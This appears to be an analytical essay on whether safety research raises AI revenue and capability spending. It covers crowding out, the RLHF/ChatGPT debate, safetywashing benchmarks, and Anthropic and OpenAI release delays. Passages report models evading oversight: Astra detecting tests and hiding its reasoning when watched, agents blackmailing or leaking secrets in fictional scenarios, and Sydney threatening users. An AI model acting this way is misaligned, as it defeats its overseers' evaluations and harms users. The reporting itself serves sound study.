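A business's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident problem, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. (This b and β are unrelated to those in the earlier models.) If a is 90 cents, b is 10 cents and β is 0.5, a business with one unit of data pays 10 cents in accident costs, and one with four units pays 5 cents. Starting from one unit, 1 per cent more data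 lowers accident costs by 0.5 per cent but total costs by only 0.05 per cent, because accidents are a tenth of the total. Starting from four units, 1 per cent more data lowers total costs by about half as much.

Each business has a target for n, at which one more piece of data costs as much as it saves. If the provider's training falls short of the target, the business makes up the difference. More safety training by the provider then leaves the final product exactly as safe as before, because the business does less of its own. Crowding out therefore happens among customers too. The product that the public uses becomes safer only when the provider's training goes past the target.

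How much a provider earns from making its model safer depends on how it bargains with its customers over the fee. The fee covers the cost of running the model plus a share of what the business gains from using it, and with equal bargaining power that share is half. If one more batch of safety data would save ten businesses $1 each, the provider can collect $5 of the $10 saved, so it won't pay more than $5 for the batch. If the batch costs between $5 and $10, the businesses would be better off jointly paying the part above $5. But they bargain after the provider has already spent the money, and by then no business has a reason to reimburse it.

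The shortfall can be large. Provider data is less useful to a particular business than the business's own, so Tsoy raises the provider's amount to a power ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.5, equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, the formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for it and its customers together, as long as the businesses are still adding data of their own. Charging per token, the small unit of text in which companies meter AI use, makes this worse, because the fee raises each customer's costs and weakens it against its competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge software developers per token, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*

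In an extension with several providers, a business can threaten to switch, which lowers the fee further but leaves the amount of safety training unchanged. If every provider adopts the same newly published safety method, competitors' models improve too, so no provider can charge extra for it. The method can then raise the industry's revenue only if people use more AI.

The model covers everyday errors like toxic language and bad advice, which become rarer as safety data grows. It leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI does not drive any of the businesses out of the market. It does not include capability spending, so it is relevant only to the first two links, not the third.

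### Are customers waiting for safer AI?

Surveys suggest that safety concerns keep some businesses from buying AI, but that most have other reasons for not buying. The most detailed survey, *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the British government's technology department (DSIT), covered 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Asked what had kept them from adopting AI, 71 per cent said they had found no use for it, 60 per cent said they lacked the skills, and only 22 per cent mentioned ethical concerns.

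About 18 per cent of all businesses in the survey called ethical concerns a significant barrier to using AI, while about 44 per cent said the same of having no use for it. The survey's summary calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier because 80 per cent of the businesses that had them called them significant, a higher share than for any other barrier. In a hundred longer interviews, most businesses said that doubts about trust had not stopped or delayed them.

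More recent surveys disagree about how much accuracy matters, partly because they ask different questions. In April 2026, PYMNTS (2026) found that only 11 per cent of executives blamed the technology's functionality and accuracy for holding back AI at their company, while more than seven in ten blamed internal problems. Gaulin, in *Human Factors Remain the Biggest Barrier to AI Adoption, Survey Finds*, reports that 93 per cent of senior data and AI leaders pointed to culture and difficulty managing change. But in Tech.co's *82% of Businesses Are Experiencing Barriers To Exploring AI*, 31 per cent of business leaders said they did not trust AI's accuracy, and 33 per cent worried about data security, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. In AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), accuracy came first among the features buyers wanted, but AlphaSense sells AI research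 tools and so has an interest in that answer.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, found that 69 per cent of businesses across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI by the winter of 2025–26. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, puts the figure at about 70 per cent of firms, but only 7 per cent describe their use as significant. Adoption rates are becoming less useful because most of the revenue still to be won would come from companies that already use AI a little. Better reliability could plausibly lead these companies to use it for more, but the surveys barely test this.

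Reliability probably matters most for the cost of checking output. In the British survey, 84 per cent of the businesses using AI said that people check its output at least to some extent. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $9 of staff time on checking for every $1 it pays for AI. A safer model that halves the checking cuts the full cost of using AI from $10 to $5.50. If use rises by half a per cent for each per cent that the full cost falls, the company buys about 35 per cent more AI at the same price. The provider keeps all the extra revenue, whereas it would have given some up if it had attracted the same use by cutting its price.

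### What people pay for trust, and how they respond to price

Studies of what people would pay for a more trustworthy assistant mostly concern privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) offered people subscription plans with randomly varied features and prices, and inferred the value of each feature from their choices. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices, but people would also pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Some safety monitoring relies on people reading suspicious conversations, so it could make a product harder to sell.

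In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with real money, people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the value given by a careful calculation of the losses, and people who used the personalised service bid more than the label was worth to them. However, no real safety certificate can offer the perfect guarantee that this label did.

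Trust may bring in new customers without making existing ones pay more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents for work and home, found that each additional unit of trust in AI multiplied the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee by 1.52. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of paying to about 60 per cent. Among those willing to pay something, trust had no clear effect on the amount. These were stated intentions, and people who trust AI probably differ from others in many ways, so making a model safer might have a smaller effect on whether people pay.

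Actual purchases give better evidence on price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model (one that anyone may download and run), so one host's price can change while the model's quality stays the same. Use fell by about 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent that a host raised its price. Much of that drop came from developers switching hosts, so the response across the whole market must be smaller. If total use rises by less than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price, a general price cut reduces total revenue in the short run. Demirer and colleagues allow that the response may be larger over several years, as companies find new uses for cheaper AI.

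*State of AI* (2026) found a much lower figure when it compared different models on OpenRouter: a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This is a poor guide to what a price change would do, because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price.

Customers pay for quality. In Demirer and colleagues' comparison of 152 models, a model that scores one point higher on a standard index of intelligence costs about 4 per cent more. At the same intelligence, open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models handled 80 per cent of the traffic at six times the price of open ones. Buyers may be paying more because they trust the company behind the model, but they could as easily be paying for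 customer support or for abilities that the index misses.

That price gap is the closest we have to market evidence that trust is valuable, but it sets only a loose upper limit on that value. OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and its users are developers who can switch models easily. None of these studies varied a model's safety and measured the effect on sales. The 0.2 in the example is therefore a guess, and the true figure could be much higher for work that companies now check by hand.

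### From revenue to capability spending

OpenAI's accounts give a first impression of how spending follows revenue. The earlier figures, which are partly projections, have its revenue rising about 2.8-fold from 2025 to 2026 and its total spending about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending grows about 0.85 times as fast as revenue, close to the 0.8 in the example. But this ratio doesn't measure the effect of an extra dollar of sales, because better models and optimistic investors raise both revenue and spending, and some of the spending is the cost of serving the customers who brought in the revenue.

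On the same figures, OpenAI's research compute spending is probably about as large as its revenue, so an elasticity of 0.8 would require each additional dollar of sales to lead to about 80 cents of additional capability spending. The dollar itself can't be the main cause, because OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns. Investors cover the difference because they expect much larger revenue later. A Toulouse School of Economics paper interprets the per-token prices as a sign of this, since in its theory they fit a provider that puts growth ahead of short-term profit.

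Expected revenue can raise capability spending much sooner than actual revenue can. If a new safeguard convinced investors that hospitals would soon let AI agents handle patient records, developers could raise and spend the money years before the hospitals paid anything. But a few hundred million dollars of ordinary sales would change Anthropic's plans as little as saving the same amount would. Google and Meta can pay for their models with advertising revenue, so their capability spending probably depends even less on current AI sales.

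The effect on K also depends on which sales the safety work makes possible. If safety research lets a bank buy only last year's model, the developer earns more but has no stronger reason to build a better one, as with money freed by crowding out. If the bank will now buy every future model as well, each improvement is worth more to the developer, and K should rise.

Some of these effects may come in jumps. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models each customer as having a minimum quality below which it will not buy. If safety counts towards that minimum, an improvement that falls just short earns nothing, while a slightly larger one can win the whole contract. An average elasticity such as 0.2 could then be badly wrong for any particular piece of research.

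### Models that guess and a chatbot company that failed

OpenAI and Anthropic sell a great deal of AI even though some of their best-known models often make things up, which suggests that customers don't value reliability highly. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort guessed on 59 per cent of the test questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, put the figure at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

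This counts against a strong second link, but less than it seems to, because the rate covers only the questions that a model gets wrong or declines to answer, and a model that knows more has fewer of those. For example, a model that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest would give wrong answers to about 18 per cent of all questions. A model that answers half correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest would give wrong answers to about 6 per cent. A programmer who can test the answers will prefer the first model, while a lawyer who can't check them may well prefer the second.

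Most of OpenAI's 2026 revenue also came in before GPT-6.2 Astra existed, and customers choose a supplier for its price, its speed and the software they already use. Establishing a link between safety and revenue would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a version of the same model that guesses less often, which nobody outside OpenAI can do.

Character.AI looks like the opposite case, a company that failed because its product was unsafe. Its chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Parents in several states then sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children and led some of them to suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In November 2025 the company stopped minors from chatting with its characters. Minors were about 10 per cent of its users by its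 own count, according to Origo's *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot* (2025). The company settled several of the family lawsuits in early 2026, but Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

In a court filing, Character.AI put its costs first among its problems, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). It was losing $8–9 million a month on computing and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) also stresses the costs. The company had other troubles too. Google had rehired its founders in 2024,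 and Disney had made it remove Disney characters.

The losses come to only 40 to 75 cents per user per month, depending on whether the company had 20 million users (Los Angeles Times) or 12 million (Mint). Most users evidently paid little or nothing. Safer chatbots might have let the company keep its teenage users and avoid the lawsuits, but it is not clear that they would have eliminated even these small losses. The qualities that make a chatbot companion dangerous to a lonely teenager may be much the same ones that keep paying adults coming back, in which case making it safer would have reduced revenue.

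Character.AI's spending was tiny compared with K, so its collapse can have had almost no direct effect on the total. The lawsuits are more relevant to companies with far more to lose. Safety work that prevents similar lawsuits against OpenAI would protect its existing revenue, and therefore some of its capability spending, even though its sales figures would not rise.

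## Can a safety technique itself raise investment? The case of human feedback

Technique spillover, the reuse of a safety method to make models more capable or cheaper, can raise or lower spending. Suppose a new method makes capability 1 per cent cheaper, and developers respond by buying η per cent more of it. Their spending then changes by about η − 1 per cent, so it rises by about 0.5 per cent if η is 1.5 and falls by about 0.3 per cent if η is 0.7.

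RLHF is the case that people argue about most. Researchers worried about the long-run dangers of AI did much of the early work on it, and a few years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains why Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. The simplest plans for aligning powerful AI have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train the model on those judgments. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgments were too expensive for this to be practical. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could study where it fails and move on to harder problems.

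### How RLHF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a lot, but it doesn't make the model try to help anyone. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company retrained its GPT-3 model in three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised training.
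2. The model writes several answers to each request and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The first model practises on more requests. The reward model scores its answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, if the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

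1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible. The reward model then replaces the people, who could never rate all the answers that the third step produces. Because it is an imperfect substitute, developers usually also penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from its state after the first step. Otherwise that model may produce strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

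### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT and asked people to compare their answers with GPT-3's on requests like those its customers had sent. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were also better at following explicit constraints. Human feedback didn't give the small model more knowledge than GPT-3, but it improved answers to these kinds of requests more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

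In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid developer service. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits "techniques developed through our alignment research" for the improvement. This is about as direct as evidence of technique spillover gets, but it doesn't show how spending responded. A company that can please its customers with a model a hundredth of the size could decide to train smaller models, or it could decide that large models are now worth much more.

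ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, growing faster than any consumer app before it.

### The argument over $10 billion

In his post, published that same month, Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet important to companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems in cruder ways. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to capability to be small, because they were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up.

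One commenter, who had argued with him about this before, was baffled to read it just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capability, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and prompted Google and Microsoft to race, and that RLHF was responsible for most of this effect.

Christiano at first called the figure totally unreasonable. He thought that if one product launch moved investment by $10 billion, the other things that mattered, such as the existence of OpenAI, good chips and Google's decisions, would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. The commenter replied with a rough estimate. Total AI investment in 2023 might be $200–500 billion. It could easily vary by half from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account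 for $50–125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that.

The two had been talking about different totals. Once Christiano saw how broadly the commenter defined AI investment, he said he would probably agree to $10 billion, since it was only 2–5 per cent of the total. He also took back part of the adding-up objection, because the typical combined effect of independent causes of equal size grows with the square root of their number. A hundred causes worth $10 billion each would therefore produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

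Another commenter thought the total was badly inflated. To invest $50 billion in a year, one company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, assuming $300,000 per person in salary and $600,000 in equipment. That is a large part of the workforce at some of these companies. The commenter put the big companies' combined investment nearer $50 billion, which would make $10 billion 20 per cent of the total. Relative to frontier developers' own budgets, $10 billion would be far larger, since Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in 2023.

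### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5 per cent would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He gave no calculation, but said the answer would depend on how fast investment was growing, how much of the growth would happen anyway, how quickly returns diminish and how scarce skilled people are.

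A toy model gives numbers of about this size. Suppose that general AI arrives when the money spent on it over the years reaches some fixed sum, and that spending doubles every year. If spending is 2 per cent higher in every future year, the sum is reached earlier by the time that spending takes to grow 2 per cent:

ln(1.02) / ln(2) years ≈ 1.5 weeks

A 5 per cent rise in investment saves 3.7 weeks. Christiano's lower figures make sense because progress needs more than money. A one-off extra $10 billion saves only the time it would take to spend that sum at the end, which is five days at the cloud companies' 2026 rate of about $740 billion a year.

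The result depends heavily on the estimate of total investment in 2023. If the $10 billion was a lasting 20 per cent rise, as the lower estimate implies, the same arithmetic gives almost 14 weeks.

The commenter reached 8 to 16 weeks by a different route, arguing that much of the new money would go directly towards general AI, so each dollar might speed it up three to five times as much as the average AI dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The commenter then raised the estimate to allow for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Christiano's own estimate for the whole ChatGPT release, including its effect on the race, was one to four weeks. The commenter said the multiplier was a guess, and nobody in the discussion offered data for it.

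### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. In his view, the public was reacting to years of progress it had missed and could suddenly try for free in a convenient form. The commenter doubted that training on examples alone would give a company enough control over what the model said. Earlier chatbots had failed mostly because they said outrageous things.

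OpenAI built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on the same kind of base model but used the full RLHF procedure only for the second, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the full procedure adds. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest gain from the first model to the second. Someone who worked with these models most days found that the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002. A third person found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better from its first day. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

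In February 2023 Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. The commenter took it as a natural experiment. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as the writer Gwern suspected, then the next best method had produced something too erratic to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had just done a poor job. The model text-davinci-002 also had no reinforcement learning, but it did not repeat itself in the ways Sydney did.

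Sydney suggests that the comparison should have been between the worst answers, not average ones. RLHF may improve a typical answer only a little while removing many of the worst, and the worst answers stop large companies from releasing a product. To that extent, RLHF affected investment through demand unlocking.

Text-davinci-002 is also a poor stand-in for a model developed without this safety research. OpenAI trained it on answers that people had rated highly, so it also used human feedback, but without a reward model. The modest gain from this model to the later one therefore reflects only the effect of training with a reward model. If the early safety work also sped up the simpler methods, its total effect was larger than that comparison suggests.

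### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought ChatGPT had come from the OpenAI team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who would have tried RLHF or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, was the only other capability-focused lab with its own RLHF system.

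That is a fair point about 2022, but it doesn't show that other companies would have been slow after seeing a reason to hurry. As Christiano suggested, it is better to ask how much spending RLHF brought forward, and by how long. If RLHF only brought $10 billion of spending forward by six months, the lasting effect could be close to zero.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have done harm, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and spending would then have jumped more abruptly. He preferred a world where the first transformative models cost $10 billion to train over one where they cost $1 billion, because a later scramble would start from a lower level of spending and have more room to accelerate. On this view, if ε is positive in the short run, it will be smaller or even negative some years later.

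He also conceded that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, it was mainly by helping to train large language models, which has little to do with RLHF. A safety programme that brings talented engineers into a frontier company can raise capability through their work, whatever effect its techniques have. In a footnote added long afterwards, he estimated that all his work on RLHF and early language models together accounted for a few tenths of a per cent of AI progress in those years, or perhaps a few days' worth.

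### What investment did next

Spending has since grown far beyond the figures in the argument. Four cloud companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is within the commenter's range for all AI investment in 2023. If ChatGPT started this boom, the argument's figure of $10 billion was far too low.

But both sides expected a boom. Christiano thought that the gap between what models could do and what people believed would close eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was right, companies would have started spending a few months later without ChatGPT and then done roughly what they did, but if the commenter was right, those months changed which companies joined the race and how hard they competed. Total spending looks the same in either case, and much of its later growth came from models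 that could write software, which neither side was arguing about.

Share prices in the days after ChatGPT's launch might show how much investors learned from it, but not how much of that was due to RLHF rather than the free website, because OpenAI launched the two together. There is also no correct way to divide credit among several things that were all necessary. One commenter compared this to two founders who would each have achieved nothing alone. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so adding their claims together counts it twice.

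I lean towards Christiano's view that others would have caught up, and towards the commenter's view that RLHF mattered to the product. Together these suggest that RLHF had a large effect on when companies spent the money and a much smaller effect on how much they eventually spent.

### How typical is RLHF?

Most safety research never ends up in a product that 100 million people use. One way to judge how often it might is to check which safety measures rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on a dozen standard capability tests, such as mathematics and reading. They combined the results into a single capability score based on the first principal component, the direction in which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test,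 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing ordinary ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Being as confident as its accuracy warrants (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
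| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability, so a company could report a bigger model as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They also found that research on supervising AI systems more skilled than their supervisors had shifted towards making models better at mathematics, which is another plausible case of technique spillover.

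RLHF belongs with the tests at the top of the table, since it trains models to give answers that people prefer. But these correlations measure how safety scores change as models get more capable, while spillover is the effect of safety work on capability. A simple fix could, for example, raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable. Developers also use RLHF to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the same technique can serve goals at both ends of the table. To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to test the same model's capability before and after applying a technique, which the InstructGPT experiment came close to doing.

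Newer studies mostly support the idea that safety is several different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of refusal were an exception, and mainly showed a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Tests scored by a language model tended to correlate with one another whatever they were meant to measure, so some of the correlations may reflect the scoring method more than safety.

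The pattern is less stable for agents, which act as well as talk. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the comparison was expanded from 21 models to 40. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety varied a lot by developer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several tests in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more, but calls this evidence preliminary.

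A negative correlation is mildly reassuring about spillover. If models get worse at something as they become more capable, research that fixes it is unlikely to work by making models more capable. The fix might still help a company sell its models, as resistance to jailbreaks surely does.

The average spillover probably depends on a few successes. Suppose, hypothetically, that donors fund 1,000 safety projects at $1 million each. One turns out like RLHF and adds $1 billion to capability spending, and the other 999 have no effect on it. On average, each dollar of safety funding then adds a dollar of capability spending, which gives an ε of 0.02 if K/F is 100 and φ is 0.5. If companies would have found the successful technique themselves within months, most of the $1 billion would have been spent anyway, only later, and the average could fall to a few cents per dollar of safety funding.

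Donors can reduce how much their safety funding adds to investment in AI capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. They meant this advice to prevent wasted effort on problems that bigger models will fix anyway, but following it would also steer money away from techniques like RLHF.

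## What happens to spending when a model has to wait for safeguards?

Research on safeguards against misuse is unlikely to make a model smarter, so it is the kind of safety work that Ren and colleagues recommend. It can still raise capability spending if a company has set itself a release condition by promising not to sell a model until its safeguards are good enough. Governments can set release conditions too, and in June 2026 the US government briefly made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

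### What companies have promised

Anthropic's conditions are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which borrows the idea of safety levels from American biology laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how the policy worked in early 2025. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search would. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the code better and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so in time, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch.

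In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready to launch, might help people build biological weapons. The company was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and its rivals were preparing their own launches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held the model back for more tests. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, so Anthropic released it.

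Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The requirements can therefore loosen without any safety research.

The effect on spending depends on which stage has to wait for safeguards. If the sale of a finished model has to wait, the company has already paid for training and loses revenue. If training has to wait, the company postpones the spending itself. If internal use has to wait, the delay mostly slows down the researchers who would have worked with the new model.

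### The smaller of what is built and what is cleared

Let B be the capability of the best model that a developer has built, and C the highest capability for which its safeguards are good enough under its own rules. The developer can then sell

min(B, C)

which means the smaller of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, that each point of capability on sale brings in $100 million a year, and that 5 per cent more safety output raises C by 5 per cent.

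| Cleared level C before | C after | On sale before | On sale after | Extra revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 126 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 98 | 102.9 | 98 | 100 | $200 million |
| 80 | 84 | 80 | 84 | $400 million |

In the bottom row, clearance is behind, and all of the extra safety work increases sales. The middle row shows that this effect stops once clearance has caught up. In the top row, clearance is already ahead, so extra safety work adds no sales.

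The reverse is true of capability spending. When C is 120, a better model earns more immediately, but when C is 80, it adds nothing to sales until the safeguards improve. A developer that expected to stay at 80 would have no commercial reason to build a better model. If capability grows with the square root of spending, a model that is 1 per cent more capable costs about 2 per cent more, so this developer would raise its capability spending by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in C. Its ε would be 2 while clearance was behind and zero while clearance was ahead.

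No real company is likely to respond that strongly. Most delays so far have lasted weeks or months, so a developer has good reason to keep building while its safeguards catch up. An unreleased model is also useful inside the company. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can also usually release a model in part, by selling it to a few trusted customers or blocking only some of its uses.

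Clearance can fall behind even while safeguards are improving. If B starts at 100 and grows by 4 per cent a month, and C starts at 120 and grows by 2 per cent, B overtakes C after a little more than nine months. From then on, safety work affects sales even though the safety policy hasn't changed. Something like this may be happening now. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow capability growth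 so that risk prevention could keep up.

### Four months with a model that Anthropic would not sell

Claude Mythos is the clearest case of safety clearance falling behind capability. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model's skill at hacking made it too dangerous for the public, and gave it only to selected organizations. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Safety work thus turned a model that the company had built into one that it could sell widely.

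Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter very critical of the company.

The wait had no visible effect on Anthropic's total spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion that thezvi says it spent on compute in all of 2025. It might have spent more if it had started selling Mythos in February, but chips and staff limited it more than money did.

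### Did Anthropic delay training once or twice?

Anthropic has twice described a training delay. In its 26 October filing, it told investors that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the purpose was to better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment.

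The delays described in the filing and the essay are very probably the same one. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the security of its weights, and their lengths are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month. The dates also fit, because a company that decided in October to postpone a November start would naturally have told investors later that month. Tech Trenches also treats them as one event. The main reason for doubt is that Hindustan Times describes a pause in training that had already begun, while the essay describes a later start. The filing also gave security as the reason, while the essay gave both security and alignment. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed that the delays are the same, but without better evidence that there were two, it would be a mistake to add them together and count twelve weeks.

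Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The delay may also have cost less than it appears. Anthropic expected the last of its SpaceXAI computing capacity to arrive in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so a January start might have suited the company anyway, though nothing published shows that this influenced the decision.

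Besides the training delay, Anthropic announced in November that it was stopping the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, although Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes this hold as covering only some of them. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with safety work exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

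### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behavior in tests proved little. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

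OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to a short account in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited about two months at most for a newer Astra model. This short wait suggests that OpenAI had not decided to build less.

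### Timing, the mix of work and the total

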